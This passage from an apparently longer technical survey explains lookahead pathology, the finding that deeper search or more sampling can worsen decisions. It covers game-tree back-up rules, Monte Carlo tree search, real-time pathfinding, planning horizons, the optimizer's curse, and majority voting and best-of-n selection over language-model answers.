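Minimax passes an estimate up the tree as if it were a position's true value. Suppose Max has two moves, and the evaluation function gives each a 60% chance of being a win. Minimax values Max's position at 0.6, the same as if Max had only one of those moves. But if the two chances are independent, the probability that at least one move wins is 1 − 0.4², or 0.84. Pearl suggested replacing the maximum and minimum with this kind of calculation, called the product rule.

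### The product rule

Write P(n, d) for the estimated probability that Max can force a win from position n, after a search d moves deep:

- P(n, 0) is the evaluation function's estimate, between 0 and 1. If the game is over at n, P is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, whatever d is.
- If it is Min's turn, P(n, d) is the product of P(m, d − 1) over all the positions m that one move can reach, because Max wins only if every reply leaves Max winning.
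- If it is Max's turn, P(n, d) is 1 minus the product of 1 − P(m, d − 1), because Max loses only if every move loses.

Multiplying is correct only if the chances are independent, so that learning that one move wins does not change the chances of the others. This holds in Pearl's board-splitting game but not in chess. The estimates must also be calibrated, so that 70% of the positions scored at 0.7 are wins. In *A Theory of Game Trees*, Tzeng and Purdom (1983) derived the product rule for games with independent positions. In their theory, deeper search leads to better moves if the evaluation function is reasonable.

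In 1983, Nau tried the rule on Pearl's game, using the share of 1s on the board as a rough estimate of the probability of winning. The table shows decision accuracy with 12 moves left.

| Moves searched | Minimax | Product rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.3% | 62.1% |
| 4 | 61.1% | 62.5% |
| 8 | 58.5% | 64.6% |
| 10 | 51.7% | 68.4% |

The two rules choose the same move when they look one move ahead, so the difference in the first row is sampling error in the 3,200 games that Nau simulated for the product rule. With the product rule, searching eight moves ahead instead of one gains only 2.5 percentage points, about twice that difference. The rule clearly stops the decline, but deeper search doesn't help much until near the end of the game. In the incremental games, where minimax already worked well, the two rules' accuracies differed by less than 1.3%.

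The product rule made better decisions but won surprisingly few extra games. Nau had the two rules play each other on 1,600 boards with ten moves, twice on each board so that each rule went first once. The product rule won between 47.8% and 54.0% of the games, depending on the search depth. When both players looked six moves ahead, the product rule was more accurate for only the first three moves, after which both played perfectly. Nau calculated that this advantage should win 53.9% of games, and the product rule won 54.0%.

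### Rules between minimax and the product rule

*An Evaluation of Two Alternatives to Minimax* (Nau, Purdom and Tzeng, 2013, first presented in 1985) compares the product rule with minimax over two games per board. It leaves out boards on which each rule won once, because the starting position decides the winner on most boards and hides any difference between the rules. At a depth of six, the product rule won both games on 61.4% of the remaining boards. At a depth of three, it won both on 43.8% and did worse than minimax.

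They also explained why neither rule should be ideal. Minimax is right if the program will never revise its estimates of the positions it has evaluated. For the product rule to be right, its probabilities must be correct and neither player can make a mistake after the first move, which would require the program to learn the true value of every position right after that move. Real programs fall in between, because they search again after each move and revise their estimates somewhat. Nau and colleagues therefore tested an intermediate rule called average propagation. At a depth of six, it beat minimax on 73.3% of the boards where one rule won both games, and it beat the product rule at every depth where the two could play differently.

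Baum makes a similar argument about what a player will learn later in the game in *On Optimal Game Tree Propagation for Imperfect Players*. By this argument, minimax is approximately right near the top of the tree, and a rule closer to the product rule is better near the bottom. A formula based on this idea beat both rules at kalah.

### Where minimax still plays better

The product rule can make mistakes that minimax avoids, even with a good evaluation function. Suppose one of Max's moves allows two replies that score 0.6 each, and both are wins for Max. The other move allows a reply that scores 0.95, which is a win, and one that scores 0.4, which is a loss. Min would choose the loss, so the first move is correct. Minimax chooses it because its lowest score is 0.6, compared with 0.4 for the second move. The product rule multiplies the scores and chooses the second move, because 0.95 × 0.4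 = 0.38 is higher than 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

The evaluation function in this example ranks every win above every loss, which is all minimax needs to play perfectly. In *Comparison of the Minimax and Product Back-up Rules*, Chi and Nau measured how far functions fall short of this standard by their "rate of heuristic flaw", the probability that, of two random positions at the same depth, the function ranks a lost one above a won one. They expected minimax to do better when this rate was low.

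Their results mostly fit the idea that the product rule does better against minimax when the evaluation function is more flawed. In kalah with three holes per player and a search depth of two, the product rule won 63.4% of games with the most flawed of four evaluation functions and 51.2% with the least flawed. In Othello, they cite experiments by Teague in which minimax won 82.8% of games against the product rule with a strong evaluation function and 63.1% with a weak one. But when they varied the rate of flaws in finer steps in Pearl's game, the relationship was not always steady.

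One finding in *Predicting the Performance of Minimax and Product in Game-Tree Searching* (Chi and Nau, 2013; first presented in 1986) is hard to reconcile with Pearl's view that early endings protect minimax. Chi and Nau compared ordinary three-hole kalah with a version that had no early endings. In ordinary kalah, the product rule did significantly better than minimax at four of the six search depths. Without early endings, minimax did significantly better at five of the six. However, these results compare the two rules at each depth, and a rule can lose to another without getting worse as it searches deeper.

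### Error-minimizing minimax

Wilson, Parker and Nau (2009), in *Error Minimizing Minimax*, kept the maximum and minimum but added an estimate of how likely each value is to be wrong. In the simple model of wins and losses, one more level of search adds error only where every move loses. Their algorithm tries to recognise those positions and ignore the deeper search there. It handles each position as follows:

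1. Label the position a win or a loss with the evaluation function, and record the function's error rate.
2. If there are levels left to search, do the same for every position that one move can reach, and combine their labels by minimax.
3. Calculate the chance that the combined label is wrong. If every move looks lost for the player to move, the label is wrong if any of the moves' labels is wrong. If some moves look won, it is wrong only if all of those are really lost and the moves that look lost are lost too. If the chance comes out above 50%, reverse the label.
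4. Compare the combined label with the one from step 1, and keep whichever has the lower chance of error.

Their example has the same shape as the earlier seven-position tree, where B leads to D and E, and C leads to F and G. The evaluation function is wrong 10% of the time. It labels D, E and F as wins for Max and G as a loss.

Both of Min's moves at B look won for Max, so the search labels B a win. That label is wrong if either D or E is wrong, and the probability of that is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. Applying the evaluation function directly to B also gives a win, but with a 10% chance of error, so the algorithm keeps the direct evaluation. At C, Min can move to G, so C looks lost for Max. This is wrong only if G and F are both really wins, and the probability of that is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%. The algorithm keeps the search result here because it is slightly more reliable than the direct label.

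At A, Max can move to B, so A looks won. This is wrong only if B and C are both actually lost, which has a probability of 0.10 × 0.91, or 9.1%. Ordinary minimax, which doesn't use the direct label for B, would have an error of 0.19 × 0.91, or 17.29%. Evaluating A with no search gives a 10% error, so the new method does slightly better than no search and ordinary minimax does worse.

Zuckerman and colleagues tested the new method on 5,000 Pearl games with 11 moves, using an artificial evaluation function that was wrong 20% of the time. At a depth of seven, it made over 20% more correct decisions than minimax, which was pathological. The new method's accuracy dipped slightly between depths seven and nine because it infers each position's kind from labels that may be wrong. The dip disappeared when the researchers supplied the true kinds.

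They also mixed Pearl's game with the incremental games by replacing some squares of an incremental board with random ones. With an evaluation function based on the share of winning squares, the new method beat minimax only when about half or more of the squares had been replaced. So the method's advantage depends on the game being fairly pathological.

The comparison with the product rule depends on the evaluation function. Wilson and colleagues ran all three methods on 10,000 Pearl games with ten moves. The product rule came out slightly ahead when the evaluation function was the share of winning squares, but the product rule itself became pathological with an artificial function that was wrong 10% of the time. At least part of the danger arises because the product rule gives exactly the same values as minimax when the function returns only 0 or 1.

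Zuckerman and colleagues tested the new method on a more familiar game, the altered version of kalah that had been pathological throughout. They ran 10,000 games on random boards for each result, with both methods searching to the same depth, and the new method won more games at every depth. However, this setting favours the new method, and the researchers found the error rate they gave the algorithm, 0.2, by trial and error.

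They named as a weakness their assumption that errors are independent. A function that misjudges a position will often misjudge the positions after it for the same reason, which makes the calculated errors wrong. They were also unsure how best to estimate error rates for realistic evaluation functions.

The method also discards useful evidence. At B, the search and the direct evaluation both indicated a win, but the algorithm kept only the more reliable of the two. If their errors are independent, with rates of 19% and 10%, and a win and a loss are equally likely beforehand, the chance that both are wrong when they agree is only 2.5%. In *Improved Decision-Making in Game Trees*, Delcher and Kasif (1992) proposed using the rules of probability to combine estimates from several levels of the tree, instead of relying on the deepest level alone. They report that this reduces pathology significantly.

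### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search, which the Go program AlphaGo used, passes up averages. It builds its tree one position at a time by repeating three steps:

1. Starting from the current position, follow moves down the tree until you reach a position that isn't in it yet.
2. Add that position and estimate its value, either with an evaluation function or by playing random moves to the end of the game.
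3. Include the result in the running average of every position on the path.

When time runs out, the program plays the move with the highest average. In UCT, the most widely used version, step 1 chooses the move with the highest value of

Q + c √(ln N / n),

where Q is the move's average so far for the player choosing it, N is the number of visits to the current position, n is the number of visits to the move, and c is a constant that controls exploration. Suppose one move has an average of 0.6 after 80 visits and another has 0.5 after 20. With c = 1, the scores are 0.84 and 0.98, so the search tries the less familiar move. With c = 0.1, they are 0.62 and 0.55, and it stays with the better average.

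UCT keeps returning to moves that do well, so their results come to dominate the averages. It will identify the best move if it runs for long enough, but this doesn't rule out a fall in accuracy before then. Khoi Nguyen and Raghuram Ramanujan looked for such a fall in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*.

They invented "critical win-loss games", in which every position is a win or a loss under perfect play. If the player to move is losing, every move loses. If the player is winning, one move chosen at random keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with a probability called the critical rate. At a rate of 0, every move from a winning position keeps the win, and at a rate of 1, only one does. A program can generate positions as the search reaches them, so the games can be very large.

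Their theorem covers games with a critical rate of 1. It states that UCT will be pathological with a budget of N positions, even if it knows the true value of every position it visits, when

c ≥ √(N³ / (2 ln N)).

A constant this large makes the search visit positions evenly, level by level, regardless of their averages. A move's average is then the share of wins among the positions below it. With two moves per position, a winning move starts with a share of 100% and a losing move with 0%, but the gap halves at each level. Seven levels further down, the shares are 67.2% and 66.4%. With a gap that small, the averages can depend more on which positions the search happens to have visited than on which move is better.

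For 10,000 positions, the constant in the theorem would have to be at least 233,000, while programs typically use a value near 1. The experiments are therefore much better evidence about practice. Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games, each up to 50 moves long, for every combination of settings, and ran between 10 and 100,000 iterations of the search. They drew the evaluations from the scores that the chess engine Stockfish gives to won and lost positions.

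With a critical rate of 1, more search led to worse decisions at all five exploration constants, regardless of the number of moves or the source of the evaluations. At 0.9, the effect appeared mainly with many moves per position and more exploration, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared. Minimax was also pathological in these games, particularly at rates of 0.7 and above.

High critical rates occur in chess. Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated a rate above 0.9 for 40% to 50% of positions in samples of about 20,000, using 20-ply searches in place of the unknown true values. But the rate varies between chess positions, and neighbouring positions have related evaluation errors, whereas the experiments drew each evaluation separately. It is not known whether Monte Carlo tree search is pathological in any real game. In Pearl's game, its accuracy stayed about level or improved with more search, although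 memory limits kept those games small.

### The cost of replacing minimax

Minimax allows a large saving in computation that is lost with the product rule and error-minimizing minimax. In the earlier tree, D scored −5 and C was worth 1. If the program has already examined C, it can stop looking at B as soon as it sees D, without evaluating E, because Min could hold Max to −5 at B, which is worse for Max than C. This is alpha-beta pruning, and if the program examines good moves first, it can search almost twice as deep in the same time. Under the product rule, every estimate affects the result, so skipping E would change it. Error-minimizing minimax needs E to calculate the error.

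The studies of these two rules gave both players the same search depth, which hides this disadvantage. In a timed game of chess, minimax would search considerably deeper, which would help it, but in a strongly pathological game the extra depth would make its decisions worse. Nau and colleagues thought the alternative rules might be useful soonest in games like backgammon, where dice make deep search impractical and pruning saves little computation.

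In Pearl's game, the product rule stopped the decline with the same evaluation function and search depth, so the decline can come from how minimax uses its estimates. But none of these rules prevents pathology in every game. The product rule relies on independent positions and reasonable probabilities, and error-minimizing minimax relies on known, independent error rates. Monte Carlo tree search does not need to examine every line, but averaging can lead it to choose bad moves in games where a single wrong move usually loses.

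## Planning without an opponent in pathfinding and puzzles

Deeper search can also lead to worse decisions when there is no opponent. The clearest practical examples come from computer games in which characters find their way across a map. Players expect a character to start walking almost at once, and the game company BioWare allows only 1 to 3 milliseconds for all the characters planning at the same time. On a large map, that may be too little time for a method such as A*, which computes the whole path before the first step. With real-time heuristic search, a character plans a short stretch, walks it, and plans again.

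Luštrek and Bulitko, in *Thinking Too Much*, studied a planner of this kind called LRTS. The map is a grid of squares, some of them blocked, and the planner repeats four steps:

1. Examine every square that the agent can reach in up to d moves, where d is the search depth.
2. For each square at the edge of that area, add the cost of walking there to the estimated distance from there to the goal.
3. If the lowest total is higher than the stored estimate for the agent's current square, replace that estimate with the total.
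4. Walk to the edge square with the lowest total.

The evaluation function here is the distance to the goal on a map with no obstacles, which is optimistic: it can be too low but never too high. Step 3, which the researchers call learning, gets the agent out of dead ends. Suppose the agent is at the end of a narrow corridor, with the goal three squares away behind a wall. The only move costs 1 and leads back to a square with an estimate of 4, so the estimate for the dead end rises from 3 to 5. After enough visits, the estimates in the corridor are so high that the way around the wall looks shorter.

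### A small tree where two steps are worse than one

Optimistic estimates are popular because they guarantee that A* finds a shortest path. That guarantee does not hold when the search stops early. *Lookahead Pathologies for Single Agent Search* (Bulitko, Li and colleagues, 2003) shows this with a small tree designed to be pathological.

The agent chooses between two branches, and each branch splits once more. The better branch has a true cost of 1, because one of its continuations costs 1 and the other costs much more. The worse branch has a true cost of 1.02, and its continuations cost 1.02 and 1.03. The estimate for each state is a random number between the estimate for the state before it and the state's own true cost. Estimates are therefore never too high, and they never fall along a path. The agent picks the worse branch 46.1% of the time when it looks one step ahead and 48.6% of the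 time when it looks two steps ahead.

Luštrek (2005), in *Pathology in Single-Agent Search*, explained the difference. Looking a step further raises the estimates for both branches, but it raises the better branch's estimate more. Each branch gets the lower of its two continuations' estimates, which tends to be smallest when both come from the same range. If both are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the lower one averages 0.33. If the second can fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the average is 0.42. The worse branch has two similar continuations, so taking the lower estimate makes the branch look better than it is. This effect is smaller for the better branch, which has one good continuation and one bad one.

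The effect depends on the details of the tree. When Luštrek raised the cost of the bad continuation to 3, the error at two steps rose to 50.7%, and when he lowered it to 1, the error fell to 42.6% and the pathology disappeared. The mistakes are also small, since the wrong branch costs only 2% more than the right one. The tree proves that optimistic estimates don't rule out pathology, but it doesn't show how often pathology would affect a real planner.

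### A thousand problems on game maps

Luštrek and Bulitko took five maps from a commercial role-playing game, with 2,765 to 16,142 open squares, and generated 1,000 problems with shortest paths of 90 to 100. They solved each problem at every search depth from 1 to 10.

They defined the error at a given depth as the share of moves that did not lie on a shortest path to the goal. The degree of pathology is the number of one-level increases in depth at which the error rises, so it can range from 0 to 9. They called a problem pathological if its degree was at least 1, and 93.7% of the problems were pathological. When they used path length instead of error, the figure was 92.8%.

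This standard is easy to meet, because a single rise of any size is enough. Ten unrelated numbers in random order would rise 4.5 times on average. More than half of the problems had a degree of two or three, so the effects of deeper search were not simply random, but they were far from reliably helpful.

An earlier version of the study gives a better idea of how serious the problem was. Luštrek and Bulitko, in *Lookahead Pathology in Real-Time Path-Finding*, used some shorter problems and counted a rise only if the error grew by more than 9%. This still left 57.7% of the problems pathological. They also reported average path lengths, which show harm across the whole set of problems:

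| Search depth | Average path length | Squares examined per move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 175.4 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 226.6 | 50.4 |
| 5 | 227.4 | 87.0 |
| 8 | 199.6 | 126.4 |
| 10 | 187.0 | 146.3 |

The shallowest search found the shortest paths on average. At a depth of five, the agent examined 11 times as many squares per move and walked 30% further. Luštrek later described the pathology in pathfinding as "common, but not very strong", which seems to understate that result.

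### The agent's own path and random squares

These figures come from squares that the agent reached by following its own plans. Luštrek and Bulitko also placed the agent on squares all over the map and checked only its first move from each. Searching one level deeper turned a right move into a wrong one on just 3.9% of these squares.

That percentage is a share of squares, so it is not directly comparable with 93.7%, which is a share of problems. An agent visited 485 squares per problem on average, so the researchers drew 485 random squares for each problem and calculated the error over all of them. Only 16.9% of the problems were pathological by this measure. Most of the pathology therefore comes from how the agent searches, learns and moves over a whole journey, not from the layout of the maps.

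They then changed one thing at a time to find the cause. The table shows the results from the main study.

| How the researchers measured the error | Pathological problems |
|---|---|
| On the agent's own path | 93.7% |
| On random squares, without learning | 16.9% |
| On squares from the agent's own path, without learning | 23.2% |
| On the agent's own path, judging moves by the original estimates | 70.4% |
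| On the agent's own path, with a new search after every move | 34.7% |
| On the agent's own path, with pessimistic estimates | 86.1% |

The third row rules out the simplest explanation, that the agent happens to enter places where deeper search misleads it. The agent enters such places slightly more often than by chance, but far too rarely to explain the pathology.

### Learning helps shallow searches more

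Part of the explanation is that learning helps shallow searches catch up. An agent that looks only one step ahead runs into dead ends and revisits the same squares many times, each time using estimates it has already corrected. An agent that looks ten steps ahead revisits fewer squares and examines many more whose estimates it has never corrected.

To test this, Luštrek and Bulitko let the agent move as usual but judged the move it would have made with the original estimates. This reduced the share of pathological problems to 70.4%. In a second test, they updated the estimates for all the squares inside the search area to make the depths more comparable. The share hardly changed, at 93.3%, which seemed to conflict with the first result. But these agents found much shorter paths and so revisited fewer squares, and the benefit of learning fell even more steeply with depth than before. The researchers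 conceded that their original reasoning might not be entirely correct, although the measurements supported its conclusion.

Learning also complicates the comparison between search depths, because depth measures only the computation an agent does for its current decision. The corrected estimates store the results of earlier searches, so a shallow agent that has passed through a corridor 20 times also relies on a good deal of past computation.

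### Searching once every d moves

How often the agent searched had the largest effect. LRTS moves to the edge of the area it has examined before it searches again, so an agent with a search depth of ten makes ten moves per search, while an agent with a depth of one searches again after every move.

When the agent searched after every move, regardless of search depth, the share of pathological problems fell from 93.7% to 34.7%. Paths also became 1.5 to 2.6 times shorter at depths above one. But at depth d, the agent examined about d times as many squares per move, and up to 4.5 times as many over the whole journey.

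So the most effective remedy for this pathology used more computation. Much of the apparent harm from deeper search came from committing to a long stretch of path based on estimates that a new search would have improved. The remaining 34.7% is still about twice the share on random squares, which the researchers attribute mostly to learning.

Searching after every move is wasteful when the current plan is clearly good, and Luštrek and Bulitko suggested looking for a compromise. In *Metareasoning in Real-Time Heuristic Search*, O’Ceallaigh and Ruml studied when an agent should search again rather than keep following its plan, and when it should stay in place to search for longer. They found that making these decisions carefully can reduce the total time an agent takes to reach its goal.

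### Optimistic and pessimistic estimates

As in the rook endgame, picking the lowest estimate favours underestimates. Suppose three routes have true lengths of 10, 11 and 12, and the evaluation function underestimates them by 1, 1 and 5. The estimates are 9, 10 and 7, so the agent takes the longest route. If the function overestimated them by the same amounts, the estimates would be 11, 12 and 17, and the agent would take the shortest. A deeper search examines more states, so it is more likely to find one whose distance is badly underestimated.

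Luštrek and Bulitko tested this by turning every underestimate into an overestimate of the same size. The share of pathological problems fell only from 93.7% to 86.1%, and the share of severe cases, those with a degree of four or more, rose from 26.8% to 50.8%. Yet the paths were nearly optimal, and 3.8 to 7.2 times shorter than with the optimistic estimates. The degree of pathology is therefore a poor guide for choosing a planner, since an agent can evidently do much better at every depth even when its error goes up and down more often from one depth to the next.

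Nobody could use these estimates in a game, because computing them requires the true distances. But they suggest that the usual preference for optimistic estimates, which makes sense for A*, may be a mistake for planners that stop early.

### The 8-puzzle

In the 8-puzzle, the player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three frame until they are in order. Zuckerman and colleagues report that Nau and colleagues found pathology in 19.7% of its positions, compared with less than 10% in the two chess endgames from the same study. These percentages measure how many positions were pathological, not how much accuracy was lost.

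Piltaver, Luštrek and Gams (2007), in *Search Pathology of 8-Puzzle*, examined when the puzzle is pathological on average. They computed the true number of moves to the solution from each of the 181,440 solvable positions, added random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 moves, and compared a five-step search with a one-step search. The noise was about as large as the error of a popular evaluation function, which adds up each tile's distance from its place as if no other tiles were in the way.

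When the researchers rounded the estimates to fewer than about ten distinct values, the five-step search made more mistakes, and with finer scales it made fewer. Pessimistic estimates led to the least pathology, estimates that erred in both directions led to more, and optimistic estimates led to the most.

In *Analysis of a Single-Agent Search*, Tavčar (2012) generated 10,000 artificial one-player trees for each combination of settings. He found more pathology under the same conditions as in minimax search: many moves per state, few distinct values and dissimilar neighbouring states. Similarity had the greatest influence, and pathology also declined as similarity increased in randomly generated mazes. Ties can build up without an opponent because, when there are many moves and few possible scores, every option soon leads to a state with the top score.

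### Choosing the depth state by state

If the best depth varies from place to place, an agent could do better by varying its depth too. In their earlier study, Luštrek and Bulitko calculated that using the best depth for each problem would have given an average path length of 107.9, 38.5% shorter than with the best fixed depth. Choosing depths this way requires knowing the results in advance, as does stopping a language model at its first correct answer.

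In *Dynamic Control in Real-Time Heuristic Search*, Bulitko, Luštrek and colleagues (2008) tried two ways to choose the search depth in practice. Both used a planner that searches again after every move, which already removes the largest cause of pathology.

The first method prepares a table for each map before the game starts. It divides the map into regions, picks a representative square in each, and finds the shallowest search depth that gives an optimal move from that square toward every other region. During the game, the agent looks up the depth for its region and the goal's region. The second method trains a classifier to predict a suitable depth from clues such as how far the agent has got in its last few moves. It needs no table and can be used on maps it was not trained on.

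On 300 problems, both methods found paths about as good as the fixed-depth planner's while expanding only a third to half as many states. The classifier came close to the best result possible for any classifier trained this way.

These savings are stronger evidence that deep search wastes computation than that it makes decisions worse. The researchers trained the classifier on the assumption that the deepest search always gives the best move, and it learned to find the shallowest search that gives the same move. It therefore can't correct the move in a state where the deepest search is wrong and a shallower one is right. The table can correct such moves because the researchers built it from truly optimal ones. But its depths are only right for the representative squares, and when the regions were large, the planner sometimes did worse than with a fixed depth.

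Choosing the depth was also not enough on larger maps. On maps of 512 by 512 squares, with search limited to 1,000 states per move, every planner that aimed directly at the final goal took a path at least four times as long as necessary. Giving the agent a series of nearby goals helped far more, since the estimates are much more accurate over short distances. With nearby goals and a variable depth, paths were 6.1% longer than optimal, and the agent expanded only about one state per move, compared with about 120 for A*. The agent needs so little search during the game partly because it uses a table computed beforehand, which takes many hours for each map.

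### Planning with an inaccurate model

All these planners know where each move leads, and only their estimates of the remaining distance are wrong. An agent that has learned the effects of its actions from experience can also be wrong about where a move leads. If its model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time and errors are independent, a prediction five steps ahead is right 77% of the time, and one 20 steps ahead 36% of the time.

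A small example shows how this can make a shorter horizon better. An agent can take a reward of 1 now or open a door that has a 10% chance of leading to a reward of 6 on the next step. The door is worth 0.6 on average, so the agent should take the 1. But it doesn't know this chance and estimates it from five earlier attempts. If even one of them succeeded, the estimate is at least 20%, and the door appears to be worth at least 1.2. An agent that looks ahead to the next step therefore makes the wrong choice 41% of the time, while one that considers only the immediate reward always chooses correctly.

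With 50 earlier attempts instead of five, the agent that looks two steps ahead makes this mistake only about 6% of the time. If the true chance were 30%, the door would be worth 1.8, and the short-sighted agent would always be wrong. The agent that looks two steps ahead would then do better even with five attempts, because it would be wrong only 17% of the time. So a short horizon helps when data are scarce and the distant rewards happen not to matter much.

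Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) analysed this trade-off in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. They represent the horizon by a discount factor γ, which makes a reward t steps ahead count γᵗ times as much as one now. A γ of 0.9 corresponds to a horizon of roughly ten steps, and 0.99 to roughly 100. Suppose the agent really cares about the future at a rate γ*, but plans with a smaller γ. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the value it loses is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

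(γ* − γ)R / ((1 − γ*)(1 − γ)) + (2R / (1 − γ)²) √(ln(2SAΠ/δ) / 2n).

S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and n is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state. Π is the number of policies that could be optimal for some model with the same rewards and γ.

The first term is the loss from ignoring distant rewards, and it disappears when γ equals γ*. The second is the loss from planning with a model learned from limited data. It grows with γ, partly because errors accumulate over more steps and partly because a longer horizon leaves more policies to choose from, which makes it easier to fit chance patterns, as with regression and tallying. More data shrink the second term, so the horizon that minimises the bound gets longer.

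The bound is a worst case and can be very loose. With γ* at 0.99 and γ at 0.9, its first term alone is 90R, although no policy could earn more than 100R. The bound explains why a shorter horizon can be better, but it is little help in choosing one. An agent would have to compare horizons on data it had not used to build the model, or represent the model's uncertainty instead of planning as if the estimates were exact.

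## Choosing among many candidates with an unreliable score

More deliberation often means comparing more options. A planner with a longer horizon has more routes to compare, and a language model can answer the same question many times so that a program can pick one answer. Each extra candidate raises the chance of finding a good option and also of finding one that only looks good.

### The optimizer's curse

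*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimate tends to be worse than its estimate, even if each estimate is right on average. Suppose three projects are all worth 0, and the errors in their estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will be 0.85 on average. With ten such projects, it will be 1.54.

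Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* that the winner's overestimate averages zero or more. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, and its true value is no higher than that option's. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's, which averages zero.

A choice can disappoint without being a mistake, as with the three projects above, which are equally good. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment falls to 0.54 and the best project has the highest estimate 73% of the time, according to Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their original article. At two standard deviations apart, the average disappointment is 0.21 and the choice is right 92% of the time.

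### When the highest estimate is still the best choice

Suppose the true values of some risky options are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the estimates have normal errors with a standard deviation of 3. Most of the variation between estimates is error, so an option's expected true value is a tenth of its estimate. But the same discount applies to every option, so the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice.

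Having more options improves the choice here, even though it also increases the disappointment. With ten options, the highest estimate averages 4.87, and the option it belongs to is worth 0.49 on average. With 1,000 options, those figures are 10.25 and 1.03, so the average gap between the estimate and the true value grows from about 4.4 to 9.2.

Problems arise when the errors differ between options. The example now includes a safe option known to be worth exactly 1. The table compares choosing the highest estimate with choosing the highest after dividing each risky option's estimate by ten.

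| Risky options | Average value from the highest raw estimate | Average value after shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.744 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.495 | 1.001 |
| 100 | 0.793 | 1.007 |
| 1,000 | 1.025 | 1.056 |

A single risky option looks better than the safe one 38% of the time. With ten risky options, at least one looks better 99% of the time, so the decision-maker almost always gives up a sure payoff of 1 for an option worth about half as much on average. The average payoff recovers as the number of options grows, because the best-looking of 1,000 options usually is quite good. A risky option is worth choosing only if its raw estimate is above 10, which is when its shrunken estimate is above 1.

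The remedy that Smith and Winkler recommend is to combine each estimate with what one believed beforehand. If true values have mean m and standard deviation τ, and the errors have standard deviation σ, the expected true value is

m + (estimate − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls estimates towards the mean, and it pulls noisier estimates further.

Ben-Haim reasonably asks where the decision-maker is supposed to get these distributions. Someone who wrongly believes that the errors have a standard deviation of 1 will divide the risky estimates by two instead of ten, and with ten risky options will end up with about 0.53, hardly better than with no shrinkage. Past cases can help. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) reports that its shrinkage method reduced bias more than existing methods did in evaluations at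 Meta, even when the method's assumptions were substantially wrong. This doesn't directly show that the method leads to better choices.

Considering more options can lead to a worse choice even when every estimate has the same chance of error, if a few errors are huge. Suppose options are worth 0 on average and never as much as 50, and each estimate is exact except for a 1% chance that a fault replaces it with 50. An option with an estimate of 50 is then no better on average than one picked at random. The chance that at least one estimate is faulty is about 10% with ten options and over 99% with 500, so someone who takes the highest estimate will usually pick the best of ten options but will almost always pick at random from 500.

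### Many answers and a perfect checker

Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so asking the same question again can produce a different answer. Suppose each answer is correct with probability p, independently of the others, and a checker recognises every correct answer without ever accepting a wrong one. The probability of success with n answers is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose a perfect checker selects from n independent answers, each correct with probability p. The chance of selecting a correct answer is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which rises with n. At p = 5%, it is 40% with ten answers and 99.4% with 100. A program that checks formal proofs comes close to being a perfect checker.

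The formula applies to one question at a time, and using the average p for a whole test makes the result far too optimistic. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed 256 answers from a small Llama model to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. About 27% of the answers were correct. If every problem had been equally hard, 20 answers per problem would have solved 99.8% of them. Even with all 256, the model produced at least one correct answer to only 88% of the problems, because its chance of solving some of them was close to zero.

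### Majority votes

Without a checker, a program can return the most common answer, a method called majority voting or self-consistency, although the winning answer doesn't need more than half the votes. It solved only 45% of the same 500 problems, and nearly all of the gain came within the first 64 answers. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, a larger Llama model produced at least one correct answer to essentially every problem in 10,000 attempts at each, but the most common answer was correct on 87%.

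The vote stops improving because more samples only make it clearer which answer the model gives most often. The vote's accuracy on a question approaches 100% if that answer is correct and falls towards zero if it's wrong, even though the samples then include more and more correct answers.

A test that mixes the two kinds of question can produce a rise followed by a fall. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and 60% of the questions are easy. The model is right 80% of the time on easy questions and 40% of the time on hard ones.

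| Votes per question | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 40.0% | 64.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 35.2% | 67.8% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 29.0% | 69.6% |
| 101 | 100% | 2% | 60.8% |

The easy questions improve quickly and then have little left to gain, while the hard ones keep getting worse. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, derived a formula for the best number of votes in this two-answer case. If α is the share of easy questions, and p₁ and p₂ are the model's accuracy on easy and hard ones, the peak (when there is one) is at about

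2 log[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / log[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))].

For the test in the table, this gives 7.4. They also observed the rise and fall in practice when GPT-3.5 answered high-school physics questions, and found that more votes helped on easy questions and hurt on hard ones.

Voting over repeated answers can lower accuracy on most questions and still raise average accuracy. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, had two small models answer each of 198 graduate-level science questions 64 times. Compared with a single answer, the vote was less accurate on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Overall accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. The questions were very hard for these models, which makes harm more common than on an ordinary test. The average can still rise because a question the model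 answers correctly 10% of the time can lose only ten points, while a question that the vote gets right can gain far more.

Choosing for each question whether to use one answer or 64 would have raised accuracy to 46.2% for Qwen and 41.0% for Llama, but making that choice required the answer key. Bahuguna tried to do without the key by stopping early when the first few answers agreed. This saved computation but hardly changed accuracy. Agreement was a poor guide to correctness. On the questions where Llama's answers agreed most, its most common answer was correct only 28.6% of the time.

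### Scores from a reward model

A program can also score the answers with a reward model, which is trained to estimate how good an answer is. Returning the answer with the highest score is called best-of-n sampling. As with moves in a game, only the ranking matters, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-n sampling.

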